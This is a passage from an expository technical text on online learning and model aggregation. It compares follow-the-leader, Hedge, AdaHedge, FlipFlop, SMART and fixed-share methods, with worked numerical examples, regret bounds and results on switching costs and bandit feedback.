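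After 100 tosses, the leader is the worse model about 16% of the time, so its average excess risk is 0.016. No selector can do better against both possible coins, because the number of heads contains all the useful information in the sample. More tosses don't reduce the 16%, because the coin in this example is fairer for larger n. The leader's excess risk is therefore about 0.16/√n.

An analyst who averages the two predictions always predicts ½ and has a squared loss of ¼ on every toss. With n = 100, this is 0.20 below the risk of the better model. Drawing one of the two predictions at random would not help, because the expected loss would be ½.

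The general guarantee is much weaker than this result. For two models, it limits the expected excess risk of mirror averaging to (2 ln 2)/n, or about 1.39/n. This is below 0.16/√n only when n is above about 76. For smaller samples, the theorem alone doesn't show that mixing is better, even though predicting ½ clearly is.

### Why the loss has to be curved

Predicting ½ does well in the coin example only because squared loss is curved. Under the loss |p − y|, averaging does no better than a random draw, as in the rain forecasts, so predicting ½ has a risk of 0.50, midway between the models' risks of 0.45 and 0.55. Its excess risk of 0.05 is about three times the leader's average of 0.016. No other mixture can beat the leader against both coins, because a mixture's excess risk under this loss is proportional to the weight it puts on the worse model.

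In *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification*, Lecué found where mixing starts to help in yes-or-no classification, using a family of loss functions indexed by a number h. The loss counts errors at h = 0, is linear in the prediction at h = 1, and is curved above 1. For h up to 1, the best possible rate for any method is √((ln K)/n), and choosing the leader achieves it. For h above 1, the best possible rate is (ln K)/n, which averaged exponential weighting achieves.

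At a given sample size, the change is more gradual. The bound for mixing is β(ln K)/n, and β must be large when the loss is almost linear. Lecué's formula gives β = 4 at h = 1.5 and β = 52 at h = 1.01. With ten models, the bound falls below √((ln K)/n) after about 37 observations at h = 1.5, but only after about 6,200 at h = 1.01.

Lecué also examined whether cleaner data would help selectors. Under a margin condition, any classifier that often disagrees with the ideal one must make noticeably more errors. A number κ of at least 1 describes how strict the condition is, with 1 the strictest. The lower bound for selectors then has the order

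((ln K)/n)^(κ/(2κ − 1)).

With κ = 2, ten models and 1,000 observations, this is 0.017, ignoring constants. That is lower than the 0.048 without the condition but well above the 0.0023 for mixing under a curved loss.

### Good on average but not in every sample

The fast rate for exponential weighting holds on average over the samples the analyst might have drawn, and a particular sample can give a much worse result. In the coin example, the difference between heads and tails is often around 10 after 100 tosses. If the analyst uses Hedge's final weights with a learning rate of ½ and skips the averaging step, a lead of 10 gives one model over 99% of the weight.

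By the normal approximation, the average risk of these weights is about 0.03 lower than the better model's. The gain comes from samples with nearly equal numbers of heads and tails, where both models keep substantial weight. But in about 7% of samples, the worse model gets more than 90% of the weight, and the risk is 0.05 to 0.10 higher than the better model's. With 10,000 tosses, the final weights have a higher risk than the better model in about 14% of samples, though by no more than 0.01.

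Lecué and Mendelson (2013), in *On the optimality of the aggregate with exponential weights for low temperatures*, proved that this failure can occur with only two models. Unless the learning rate shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, the final weights can have an excess risk of order 1/√n with at least some fixed probability. At high learning rates, the average excess risk can also be of this order. With about √(n ln n) models and a high learning rate, in nearly every sample the weights can concentrate on a model that is worse than the best by at least order 1/√n.

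Lecué and Mendelson cite Audibert's proof that averaging the weights over the rounds can still give an excess risk of order 1/√n with a fixed probability. The excess risk stays low on average because the averaged version beats the best model in other samples.

Lecué and Mendelson conclude that in practice exponential weighting "simply should not be used" in this setting. That is a reason to look for a more reliable mixture. It does not justify selecting instead, at least in the coin example, where the leader is wrong in 16% of samples and then has the full excess risk of 0.10.

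#### Scoring the midpoint

Van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors*, make the mixture more reliable by scoring each model using the loss of the midpoint between its prediction and the current mixture's prediction. They then apply exponential weighting to these losses and average over the rounds as before.

In the coin example, ordinary scoring changes the difference between the two models' totals by 1 on every toss. With midpoint scoring, a leader that has almost all the weight gains only about ¼ on its rival when it is right, but loses about ¾ when it is wrong. It can therefore keep almost all the weight only if it is right more than three quarters of the time, which is also when relying on it alone is better than predicting ½.

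For squared loss with predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, the excess risk is at most

[4 ln K + 16 ln(1/δ)]/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten models and δ = 5%, this is about 57/n, or 0.057 after 1,000 observations. The bound is not useful for small samples. Someone who always predicts ½ never loses more than 0.25, and the bound exceeds that until n is about 230.

Several earlier methods had achieved this rate for squared loss. Van der Hoeven and colleagues' proof is simpler and covers a wider class of bounded, curved losses. They also warn that standard techniques for turning a good average result into a reliable one may not work for mixtures. Foster and colleagues' earlier proof for logistic regression was wrong for this reason.

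### When selecting is good enough

The lower bound for selectors describes difficult cases, and many real problems are easier. Lecué and Mendelson discuss the Bernstein condition, under which choosing the leader also has an excess risk of order (ln K)/n. Let D be a model's loss on a random observation minus the best model's loss on the same observation. In its strongest form, the condition requires a constant B such that, for every model,

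E[D²] ≤ B × E[D].

A model that is almost as good as the best one on average must therefore have losses similar to the best one's case by case. The nearly fair coin violates this condition. D is always 1 or −1, so E[D²] is 1, while E[D] is only 1/√n. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, E[D] would be 0.8 and B = 1.25 would be enough.

Under squared loss, the condition holds if one of the models is the true regression function. It can fail if the true function lies about midway between two models, which is where mixing helps most. When the condition holds, ordinary exponential weighting is also reliable, and its excess risk depends mainly on the number of models close to the best one. Adding many poor models then has little effect on the bound.

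Simulations also suggest that selecting works well when the data clearly favour one model. *Adaptive Regression by Mixing* (Yang, 2001) introduced a method that splits the sample to assess and weight the candidate models. In simulations, the method did better than selecting by AIC or BIC unless the error variance was very small.

Yang (2003), in *Regression with Multiple Candidate Models*, found a similar pattern for linear regression. Selecting could have a lower risk when the noise was weak relative to the signal, but mixing did better, and sometimes much better, when there was more noise. A mixture of the estimates from AIC and BIC behaved like the better of the two, which is useful because the analyst seldom knows which criterion suits the data. Mixing also did better than bagging, a version of Breiman's remedy that uses resampled data, so its advantage probably came from more than stabilising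 the selection.

Besides their instability measure, Yuan and Yang developed a compromise that screens the candidate models and mixes only those that remain. Screening saved computing time and could also improve accuracy.

### Signals close to the noise level

Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, work out how much mixing can gain in a common family of linear regressions, where each model adds one more variable in a fixed order and all are fitted to the same data. They compare the risk of the best single model with that of the best fixed set of weights, choosing both with knowledge of the truth, and call these oracle risks.

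Each new variable has a strength θ², which measures how much it explains beyond the earlier variables. Estimating its effect adds σ²/n to the risk, where σ² is the noise variance, and leaving it out adds θ². If the variables are ordered from strongest to weakest, the best single model includes those with θ² above σ²/n. The best average includes every variable but multiplies its estimated effect by θ²/(θ² + σ²/n). The table gives the risk that one variable adds, in units of σ²/n.

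| Signal strength | Best single model | Best average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 9% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1% |

Averaging helps most with variables whose signals are close to the noise level σ²/n. Cui and Yang prove that its relative advantage remains substantial in large samples if and only if such signals account for a lasting share of the best single model's risk. This advantage is always less than 50%.

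Mixing's advantage over selecting can vanish even as the number of these borderline signals grows. In one of Cui and Yang's examples, about √n signals are borderline (at the noise level), n^(1/4) are strong and n^(3/4) are weak. As n grows, the advantage approaches 50% if the weak signals add up to very little, 25% if their total equals that of the borderline signals, and zero if their total is much larger.

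The noise level falls as the sample grows, so the advantage lasts only if new coefficients keep ending up near that level. If the coefficients fall slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the best average's advantage settles at about 21%. If they fall exponentially, only a few are near the noise level at any sample size, and the advantage disappears. Cui and Yang's simulations show the same contrast.

When the variables are not in order of strength, the result depends on average strengths within blocks of neighbouring variables. A poor order can make averaging look very good. For example, if only the last of 20 variables has any effect, with a strength of 19 units, the best single model has a risk of 20 units and the best average has a risk of 10.5. Putting that variable first would reduce both risks to 1 unit, so correcting the order would help far more than averaging.

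Oracle risks leave out the error from using the data to choose the model or the weights. When averaging has little to gain over selecting, this error can make averaging predict worse, just as estimated weights often predict worse than equal ones in the forecast combination puzzle. This probably explains why selecting could do better in Yang's low-noise simulations, where few signals would have been borderline.

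Cui and Yang also show how to use data to estimate how much mixing could improve on selecting. They correct the observed signal strengths for noise, estimate the lowest risk for each approach, and calculate the relative difference. With normally distributed errors, they can add a confidence interval that is valid at any sample size. But in some of their simulations, the 95% intervals covered almost the whole possible range.

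They tested the estimate on the prices of 53,576 diamonds, using 23 variables for weight, dimensions and quality. They fitted the models to samples of 500 to 25,000 diamonds and repeated this 500 times. The estimated gain from averaging and the actual reduction in prediction error both shrank as the samples grew. Averaging had a lower mean error at every sample size, but the difference was negligible in the largest samples. An economist with forty quarters of data and dozens of indicators is likely to have more borderline signals, and therefore more to gain from mixing.

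## Whether one method can suit both easy and hostile data

Follow-the-leader does best when one model stays ahead, and Hedge with a low learning rate does best when the lead keeps changing. The learner has to choose between them before knowing which kind of data will come. Several methods avoid this choice by starting close to follow-the-leader and becoming more cautious as the losses come in.

### Running a second Hedge over the two methods

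The learner could treat follow-the-leader and a cautious Hedge as two models and run another Hedge over them. De Rooij and colleagues explain that this doesn't work well because the second Hedge has its own regret relative to the better of the two methods, and that regret can be far larger than the better method's regret.

In the altered alternating sequence, one model never loses the lead. After 1,000 rounds, follow-the-leader has a regret of ½ and Hedge tuned for 1,000 rounds has a regret of about 10. A second Hedge choosing between them is guaranteed only to stay within 18.6 of the better one, so the upper limit on its regret is about 19, which is higher than the regret of either method alone.

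The guarantee is this weak because it depends on total losses. Both methods lose about 500, and their totals differ by only 2%, although one method's regret is about twenty times the other's. A learner that switches between the methods could even do worse than both, if it happened to use each one in the rounds when the other did better.

### AdaHedge

AdaHedge, which de Rooij and colleagues developed from an earlier method by Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, lets the losses set the learning rate. Hedge's usual tuning assumes the largest possible mixability gap (the learner's loss minus the mix loss) in every round. AdaHedge measures the actual gap after each round and sets

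η = (ln K)/G,

where G is the mixability gap accumulated so far. G starts at zero, so the learning rate starts at infinity and falls only as G grows. The table follows the first four days of the rain forecasts, where ln K is about 1.10.

| Round | Learning rate | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Learner's loss | Mixability gap | G after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
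| 2 | 5.49 | 0.692 | 0.077 | 0.231 | 0.538 | 0.089 | 0.289 |
| 3 | 3.80 | 0.318 | 0.465 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 0.003 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.289 | 0.421 | 0.289 | 0.345 | 0.031 | 0.323 |

On the first day the learner lost 0.4 and the lowest cumulative loss rose by 0.2, so G became 0.2. On the second day the leader, A, did worst, and the learning rate fell again. The three models did almost equally well on the third day, so the rate hardly changed. Over all six days the learner lost 2.25, slightly more than follow-the-leader (2.10) or Hedge with η = 1 (2.19).

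AdaHedge's regret is at most 2G. Because the learning rate never rises, the total mix loss exceeds the best model's loss by at most (ln K)/η, which is at most G, and the mixability gaps add another G. De Rooij and colleagues then show that G² grows by roughly v ln K per round at most, where v is the variance of the models' losses under the learner's weights. For losses between 0 and 1, v cannot exceed ¼. If the best model loses L\* in T rounds, the regret is at most

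2√(L\*(T − L\*)(ln K)/T) + (16/3) ln K + 2.

For ten models and 1,000 rounds, this limit is about 62 if the best model has a total loss of 500, and 28 if its total loss is 20. Hedge's limit is 34 in both cases, but only if the learner sets the learning rate η in advance for 1,000 rounds.

The variance v is also small when one model has nearly all the weight, and G then almost stops growing. In the example with one perfect model among ten, AdaHedge's regret levels off at about 1.5, compared with 17 for Hedge tuned for 1,000 rounds and 0.9 for follow-the-leader. The units of the losses don't matter either, because doubling every loss doubles G and halves the learning rate, which leaves the weights unchanged.

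AdaHedge can still become too cautious. De Rooij and colleagues describe a "nasty feedback loop" in which a few difficult early rounds lower the learning rate, making the weights more even. More even weights can increase the mixability gap in later rounds, which lowers the rate further. The learner may then have high regret on data that follow-the-leader would have handled easily.

### FlipFlop

De Rooij and colleagues designed FlipFlop to escape this loop by alternating between follow-the-leader and AdaHedge. It keeps two running totals of the mixability gap, F for the rounds that use follow-the-leader and G for the rounds that use AdaHedge.

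1. The learner starts by following the leader, and changes to AdaHedge when F exceeds 1.91 × G.
2. It uses AdaHedge, with a learning rate of (ln K)/G, until G exceeds 1.243 × F. It then follows the leader again.

The weights always depend on the models' full records, whichever method the learner is using. The alternation keeps the two totals within a constant factor of each other, so the regret is at most a multiple of the smaller one, plus a constant. F can never exceed the regret of follow-the-leader, and G has a worst-case limit like AdaHedge's. For losses between 0 and 1, FlipFlop's regret therefore satisfies both of these bounds on every sequence:

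- 5.64 × (regret of follow-the-leader) + 4.64
- 5.64√(L\*(T − L\*)(ln K)/T) + 35.53 ln K + 7.78√(ln K) + 7.54

In the first 1,000 rounds of the original alternating sequence, FlipFlop follows the leader in stretches of 1, 2, 4, 9 and 22 rounds and uses AdaHedge the rest of the time. Its regret is about 32, compared with about 13 for AdaHedge alone and nearly 500 for follow-the-leader. De Rooij and colleagues note that FlipFlop's constant factor also appears in simulations, so it isn't just due to loose proofs.

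#### Three experiments with a steady leader

De Rooij and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data with two models and 1,000 rounds. In three of their experiments, model A lost 1 in the first round and model B lost 0. In each later round, exactly one model lost 1, and the researchers chose which one so that B's lead stayed close to a target.

| Target for B's lead after t rounds | Final losses of A and B | Methods with low regret | Methods with much higher regret |
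|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 501 and 499 | follow-the-leader, FlipFlop | AdaHedge, Hedge with η = 1, Hedge tuned for 1,000 rounds |
| t^0.4 | 508 and 492 | follow-the-leader, FlipFlop, Hedge with η = 1 | AdaHedge, Hedge tuned for 1,000 rounds |
| t^0.6 | 532 and 468 | follow-the-leader, FlipFlop, Hedge with η = 1, AdaHedge | Hedge tuned for 1,000 rounds |

The constant target of 1.5 produces the altered alternating sequence, on which AdaHedge's regret was close to its worst-case limit. The cautious methods also did badly when the totals ended at 508 and 492, because with the learning rate recommended for 1,000 rounds, 0.0745, a lead of 16 still leaves the worse model with about 23% of the weight. AdaHedge had the same problem when the lead grew as t^0.4, because its learning rate can fall about as fast as 1/√t, which more than offsets the growth in the lead. When the lead grew as t^0.6, it more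 than made up for the falling rate, so AdaHedge's weights settled on the better model and its regret stayed bounded.

These experiments show that caution can make a learner do worse even when the better model never loses the lead, but their data are unusually regular. If a fair coin decided which of two equally good models lost in each round, their totals after 1,000 rounds would typically differ by about 32, so a final difference of 16 would be very weak evidence that one model was better. Follow-the-leader did well because A never came close to overtaking B, which is unlikely in real data when the final lead is so small.

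De Rooij and colleagues also asked whether one method could keep its regret within a constant factor of Hedge's at the best fixed learning rate in hindsight. They left the question open, but proved a partial result for two models with losses of 0 or 1. If Hedge's regret stays bounded at any fixed rate, so does follow-the-leader's, and therefore FlipFlop's.

### A learning rate that falls on a schedule

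A learner may not need to measure anything to adapt to easy data. Setting η = 2√((ln K)/t) in round t lets Hedge run without knowing the number of rounds, and Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that this schedule also adapts to a fixed source. If each round's losses are an independent draw and one model is best by a gap Δ, the learner's expected excess loss over that model is at most

(4 ln K + 25)/Δ,

for three or more models and any number of rounds.

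The proof divides the run into two phases. The first lasts about (8 ln K)/Δ² rounds, during which another model may still lead by chance. The worst-case guarantee limits the excess loss in this phase to order (ln K)/Δ. In the second phase, the best model's lead over each other model is very likely to be at least half its expected size, so it grows in proportion to t. The learning rate falls only like 1/√t, so the lead multiplied by the learning rate grows like √t, and the inferior models lose weight fast enough to keep the excess loss in this phase small.

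A constant rate tuned for a long run doesn't have this advantage because it is too low in the early rounds. Neither does the doubling trick, because it discards the models' past losses at the start of each block. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that the doubling trick's regret is also of order √(T ln K) in the example with one perfect model. With ten models and 1,000 rounds, the regret in that example is about 1.8 with the falling rate, 17 with the constant rate and 45 with the doubling trick. The falling rate does slightly worse than the constant rate on the alternating sequence, with a regret of about 13 compared with 9.5.

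Mourtada and Gaïffas also compared the methods in simulations. In one, ten models had independent errors, with error rates of 30% for the best, 40% for two others and 50% for the remaining seven. Averaged over 50 runs, the falling rate did nearly as well as AdaHedge and follow-the-leader, while the constant rate and the doubling trick had higher regret. In another, two of three models exchanged the lead for 79 rounds before one became permanently better. Follow-the-leader built up a large regret during those 79 rounds, while the constant rate and the doubling trick did so afterwards.

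The fixed schedule can do poorly when several models are nearly as good as the best and tend to fail in the same rounds. Suppose one model fails whenever the best one does, and also in one extra round out of a thousand. The two can be compared with very little noise, so a learner could safely use a high learning rate, but the schedule lowers it anyway. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that regret can grow like √(T ln K) in such cases, while some methods that adjust to the losses keep it of order ln K.

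### Abandoning the leader once

*The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning* (Banerjee, Bhatt and Yu, 2024) proposes a simpler combination than FlipFlop. The learner follows the leader until its regret passes a threshold, then switches permanently to a method with a worst-case guarantee, such as Hedge.

The idea comes from the ski-rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis each day or buy a pair. If the skier rents until the total rent equals the purchase price and then buys, they never pay more than about twice the lowest possible cost. Following the leader is like renting, and switching to Hedge is like buying.

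The comparison works because the regret of follow-the-leader never falls from one round to the next, and the learner can calculate it at any time. If it has reached 10 by round 100, it will be at least 10 at the end. Suppose Hedge's regret over the whole run is at most g. With g as the threshold, SMART's regret is at most

2 × min(regret of follow-the-leader, g) + 1.

If follow-the-leader's regret stays at or below g, the learner never switches to Hedge, and the option to switch adds no regret. If the learner does switch, its regret so far is at most g + 1. It then starts Hedge with an empty record, which adds at most another g, for a total of at most 2g + 1. Choosing the threshold at random from a suitable distribution between 0 and g lowers the factor of 2 to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, on average.

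On the alternating sequence with 1,000 rounds, g is 18.6 and the learner stops using follow-the-leader after 38 rounds. Its final regret is at most about 37.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that no method can bring the factor below about 1.43 for long runs. When two models make opposite yes-or-no predictions and a fair coin decides the outcomes, every method has the same expected regret, about √(T/2π). A rule that Thomas Cover published in 1966 has this regret on every sequence. Follow-the-leader does better than Cover's rule on some sequences and worse on others, and the smaller of the two regrets averages only about 70% of √(T/2π). No method can match the smaller regret on every sequence, because its average regret would then be lower than is possible.

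SMART has a much lower factor than FlipFlop's 5.64, and SMART works with any method that has a worst-case guarantee. But the learner has to know the number of rounds to set SMART's threshold, and SMART cannot return to follow-the-leader if the data become easy later. FlipFlop can switch back, and its second guarantee also improves when the best model's total loss is small. Banerjee and colleagues offer a version of SMART with a similar improvement for small losses, which restarts with a higher threshold when the losses exceed its current estimate.

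### Records that are partly corrupted

Data may also come from a fixed source with some hostile interference. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, give the example of a recommendation system whose feedback includes clicks from malicious users. In their setting, each round's true losses are drawn independently of other rounds, but an opponent can alter them before the learner sees them. The corruption level C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any model's loss. The learner aims for a low true loss.

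Hedge with η = √((ln K)/t) has an expected excess loss over the best model of order (ln K)/Δ + C, and running it doesn't require knowing Δ or C. A rough calculation shows why C isn't multiplied by a large factor. If the opponent puts the best model C units behind, that model takes about C/Δ rounds to catch up. The learner loses about Δ extra in each of those rounds, or about C in total. No method can avoid a term of order C, because an opponent can hide all differences between the models for the first C rounds.

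The result depends on how the learner calculates the weights. In the standard version, the learner multiplies each model's cumulative loss by the current learning rate. In another version, it multiplies each loss by the rate at the time, which lets it update the old weights directly. The two versions are identical if the rate is constant. If the rate falls, the second version gives early losses more influence, and Amir and colleagues prove that its excess loss can be of order C/Δ.

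Suppose two models have a gap of 0.1, and an opponent completely reverses their order for the first 20 rounds. Ignoring noise, the better model regains the larger weight after about 220 rounds with the standard version and about 1,800 with the second version. Amir and colleagues simulated two models with gaps from 0.05 to 0.4 and found that the second version did better on clean data but much worse when they corrupted the early rounds.

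### With only tens of rounds

Most of these guarantees are too loose to help a learner with fifty rounds. For ten models and a gap of 0.1, the bound for the falling learning rate is 342, which is lower than the worst-case limit of √(T ln K) only after about 51,000 rounds. The constants in Amir and colleagues' proof give about 40,000 for the same example, even without corruption. FlipFlop's worst-case bound includes more than 100 units regardless of the number of rounds.

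The methods do much better than these bounds. The table gives each method's regret bound for ten models and 50 rounds, and its actual regret on two of the earlier examples. Hedge and SMART use a learning rate set for 50 rounds.

| Method | Guaranteed limit on any data | One perfect model among ten | Alternating sequence, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-leader | none below 50 | 0.9 | 24.8 |
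| Hedge, constant rate | 7.6 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Hedge, falling rate | 10.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| AdaHedge | 25.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| FlipFlop | none below 50 | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| SMART | 16.2 | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Hedge with a falling rate and AdaHedge do well on both examples, and neither requires the number of rounds in advance. The falling rate has the better guarantee, but it requires losses between 0 and 1, while AdaHedge works in any units. FlipFlop and SMART match follow-the-leader on the easy data, but their regret on the alternating sequence is about twice AdaHedge's. The improvement on easy data is less than one unit, which is small compared with that extra risk. AdaHedge also did almost as well as follow-the-leader in the best class of GDP models, with only 48 quarters of data.

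The choice of method matters much less when the models are close in quality and the source is fixed. With two models whose error rates are 30% and 35%, follow-the-leader makes on average about 0.9 more errors than the better model over 50 rounds. Equal weighting makes 1.25 more, and every version of Hedge falls between the two. The difference is about a third of an error, so choosing a cautious method does little harm here.

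## Whether fast response and few switches are compatible

With full feedback, a learner can closely follow changes in which model is best with less switching than one might expect. It can weight the models by fixed share, in which a model regains weight quickly once it becomes the best. It can then choose which model to use by lazy sampling, which switches only when the weights change.

In the fixed-share example with two models whose losses differ by 1 in every round (η = 0.5 and α = 0.01), when the best model changes, the new one's weight rises from 2.5% to 97.5%. Under lazy sampling, the learner never leaves a model whose weight is rising, so it switches at most once per change, and 0.95 times on average. Once the weights settle, the learner doesn't switch until the next change. A learner who drew a new model every round would switch about 49 times in 1,000 rounds without a change.

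Noise brings fast response and few switches into conflict. If the models make independent errors at rates of 30% and 35%, a rough calculation gives about 40 switches per 1,000 rounds with the same settings, even though the same model is better throughout. Follow-the-leader would switch about four times in total, however long the run.

The worst-case guarantee still has the same order with a charge c per switch. In each round, the loss update moves at most η/4 of the weight and the share update at most α. Tracking regret plus charges is therefore at most

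C/η + ηT/8 + c(ηT/4 + αT),

where C is the part of the tracking-regret bound that covers the unknown models and times of change. For ten models, 1,000 rounds, five changes and α = 0.005, C is 44.8. A charge of 1 raises the limit from 150 to about 264, with at most 91 expected switches.

### Restarting at fixed intervals

A simpler way to adapt to change is to discard the record every k rounds and start again. In *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs*, Mhaisen and Iosifidis analyse this policy for learners that choose from a continuous range, such as the share of a portfolio to keep in bonds. Their learner follows a randomly perturbed leader and uses lazy sampling to limit switches.

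Without restarts, a single change can make tracking regret grow in proportion to T, as it can with Hedge, because new evidence first has to outweigh the old. Mhaisen and Iosifidis prove that adding symmetric noise to the record doesn't help.

With a restart every k rounds and τ changes of the best choice, the lower bound on tracking regret plus switching charges is of order

kτ/log(T/τ) + T/√k.

The first term comes from late responses, since the learner may stay with the wrong choice for much of a block after a change. The logarithm appears because the opponent draws the spacing of the changes at random, which makes the same random sequence hard for every restart period. The second term comes from relearning, since a lazy learner can have a regret of order √k in each of the T/k blocks.

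Ignoring the logarithm and constants, the two terms are equal when k = (T/τ)^(2/3), and each is then T^(2/3)τ^(1/3). For T = 1,000 and τ = 2, this means restarting about every 63 rounds.

| Restart period k | Late responses, kτ | Relearning, T/√k | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 316 | 336 |
| 63 | 126 | 126 | 252 |
| 250 | 500 | 63 | 563 |

This lower bound applies only to the lazy perturbed leader with a fixed restart period. Mhaisen and Iosifidis offer a better method, which runs copies of that algorithm with restart periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on (ten copies for 1,000 rounds). A second algorithm weights the copies, scoring each by its expected loss plus the switching costs it would have incurred on its own. The learner then draws from the weighted mixture by lazy sampling.

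The combined method has a total of order √((τ + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't require τ as an input. In the example this is about 55, compared with 126 for each term at the best fixed period. No method can improve on this order, even if switching is free.

Less is known when the best choice drifts a little in every round. If it travels a total distance P, the proven limit is of order T^(2/3)P^(1/3) for large P. Mhaisen and Iosifidis leave open whether √(T(1 + P)) is possible. The problem is hard because the learner incurs the full switching cost for every change, however small, while P measures only how far the best choice moves.

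### Low regret over every interval

The algorithm that weights the copies comes from Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*. They proved a guarantee for every interval of the run at once. For K models and a charge c per switch, the learner's regret plus charges over any interval of L rounds is at most of order

√((c + 1) L ln(KT)).

Under this guarantee, early success can't make up for poor results later, because the learner's results from round 600 to round 700 must also be close to those of the best model in those 100 rounds. For ten models, 1,000 rounds and a charge of 1, the expression is about 43 for an interval of 100 rounds. It exceeds the interval length L when L is below about 18, so even ignoring the omitted constant, it gives no guarantee for intervals shorter than that.

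The guarantee also limits tracking regret. If the best model changes τ times, the guarantee applies to each of the τ + 1 stretches between changes. The square roots of their lengths add up to at most √((τ + 1)T), and each boundary adds at most c. Daniely and Mansour show that a learner with low regret on every interval cannot avoid some dependence on ln T, even without switching charges. Their method needs full feedback, losses fixed in advance and a known number of rounds.

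They developed it to combine regret with another standard, the competitive ratio, which compares the learner with someone who knows the future and may switch whenever it is worthwhile. Their example is a computer that keeps some pages in fast memory and must fetch any others a program requests. With room for 100 pages, one of their algorithms needs at most about ten times as many fetches as the best schedule with perfect foresight, apart from a constant. It also has low regret against the best fixed set of pages on every long interval. A factor of ten is a weak guarantee, but it holds however often the best set changes.

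### When the learner cannot afford to follow

A learner with a strict limit on movement can fail even when they predict every change correctly. Patel (2026), in *When Is Tracking Affordable?*, studies a learner who chooses a point on a line and can move a total distance of at most S. The best point stays at one end for a long block of time, then switches to the other, and so on. The learner knows this schedule in advance.

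Suppose the ends are 1 apart, the best point crosses ten times in 1,000 rounds, and the loss is the distance from it. A learner allowed to travel 5 units can follow about half the crossings. After that it has to stay where it is and is wrong about half the time, so its regret is about 250. Patel proved that regret grows in proportion to T whenever S is below some constant fraction of the distance the best point travels. The proof doesn't determine that fraction precisely, but in Patel's calculations the extra loss disappears only when S equals the full distance.

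The total distance the benchmark moves can exaggerate how hard the problem is. If the best point keeps moving within a small region, it travels far over a long run, but a learner that stays near the middle of that region loses little.

### Choosing data windows for a portfolio

An investor who estimates returns from recent prices has to decide how many days to include. A shorter window responds faster but gives noisier estimates. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (Liu and Hsieh, 2026) treats each window length as a model. Every day, the learner computes a portfolio from each model and holds a weighted average of them.

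Trading costs arise when the models' proposed portfolios change and when the weights on them change. If one model always holds shares and another always holds bonds, neither trades, but a learner that moves weight between them does. Liu and Hsieh prove that the combined portfolio's turnover is at most the weighted average of the models' own turnover plus the total change in the weights. They therefore include each model's trading costs in its loss and add a separate term for the changes in weight.

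For fixed share, this extra term grows with both the learning rate η and the shared fraction α. When there are trading costs and at least one change, the α that minimises the bound is always below the actual rate of change, so an investor who pays to trade should respond a little less readily. Regret per day still goes to zero if the number of changes grows more slowly than the number of days.

In a simulation of 32 stocks over 2,000 days, returns depended on the previous 63 days in the first half and on the previous 5 in the second. Fixed share moved its weight to the new best window faster than Hedge. The researchers also tested both methods on stocks from two US indices, with eight windows from 5 to 126 days and a cost of 0.1% of turnover. They compared the results with those of two older methods that don't choose among windows: the universal portfolio, which averages over all fixed mixes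 of the stocks, and exponentiated gradient, which adjusts the stocks' weights directly.

| Method | Dow Jones, 2021–24: return | Largest fall from a peak | S&P 500, 2020–26: return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge over windows | 21% | 24% | 567% | 57% |
| Fixed share over windows | 18% | 23% | 461% | 59% |
| Universal portfolio | 49% | 20% | 205% | 38% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 48% | 20% | 206% | 38% |

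Hedge earned more than fixed share in both samples, so fixed share's faster response didn't increase returns. Choosing among windows did worse than the older methods in one sample. In the other, it did much better but had deeper losses. Two overlapping periods in one country's stock market are too little evidence to rank the methods, but they give no support for tracking window lengths more closely.

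### When the learner sees only the model it uses

The conflict is much stronger under bandit feedback, because the learner has to switch to another model to learn how well it performs. Without a charge for switching, the best possible regret is of order √(KT) for K models over T rounds. With a charge of 1 per switch, it rises to order T^(2/3) for fixed K, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A learner can reach this order by keeping the same model throughout each block of b rounds. It then switches at most T/b times, but it has only T/b separate observations to learn from, which raises its regret to order √(KTb). The limit on switches and the regret order are equal when b = (T/K)^(1/3), where each is K^(1/3)T^(2/3).

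Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that no method can do much better. In their construction, all the models' losses rise and fall together, and one model, unknown to the learner, is better by a small gap ε in every round. A shop that sees only the sales under its current pricing model has the same difficulty, since it can't tell whether low sales are due to the model or to a slow month.

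If conditions varied independently from month to month, the shop could try each model for a long period and compare the averages, with very few switches. But if conditions drift like a random walk, results from distant periods aren't comparable, and the shop can cleanly compare only the rounds just before and just after a switch. Each comparison is noisy, so detecting a gap of ε between models takes on the order of 1/ε² switches.

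Over T rounds, the opponent sets the gap ε between the models near T^(−1/3). The learner then needs about T^(2/3) switches to find the better model. If it fails to, it loses about εT, which is also about T^(2/3). With 1,000 rounds and a gap of 0.1, both the number of switches and the loss are on the order of 100.

An ordinary random walk would eventually carry the losses outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues avoid this with a multi-scale random walk, in which each round's common level equals an earlier round's level plus fresh noise. To find the earlier round, they write the round's number in binary and change its last 1 to 0, so round 180 (10110100) builds on round 176 (10110000). In a run of 1,000 rounds, at most ten such steps lead back to the start, which keeps the level from wandering far. At most ten steps also cross any one point in time, which limits how much a switch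 can reveal.

They also show that an opponent can force any bandit method with a regret of order √T to switch in nearly a constant fraction of rounds. But Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cite a result that order K ln ln T switches are enough for a regret of order √(KT) when the source is fixed.

#### More information from each switch

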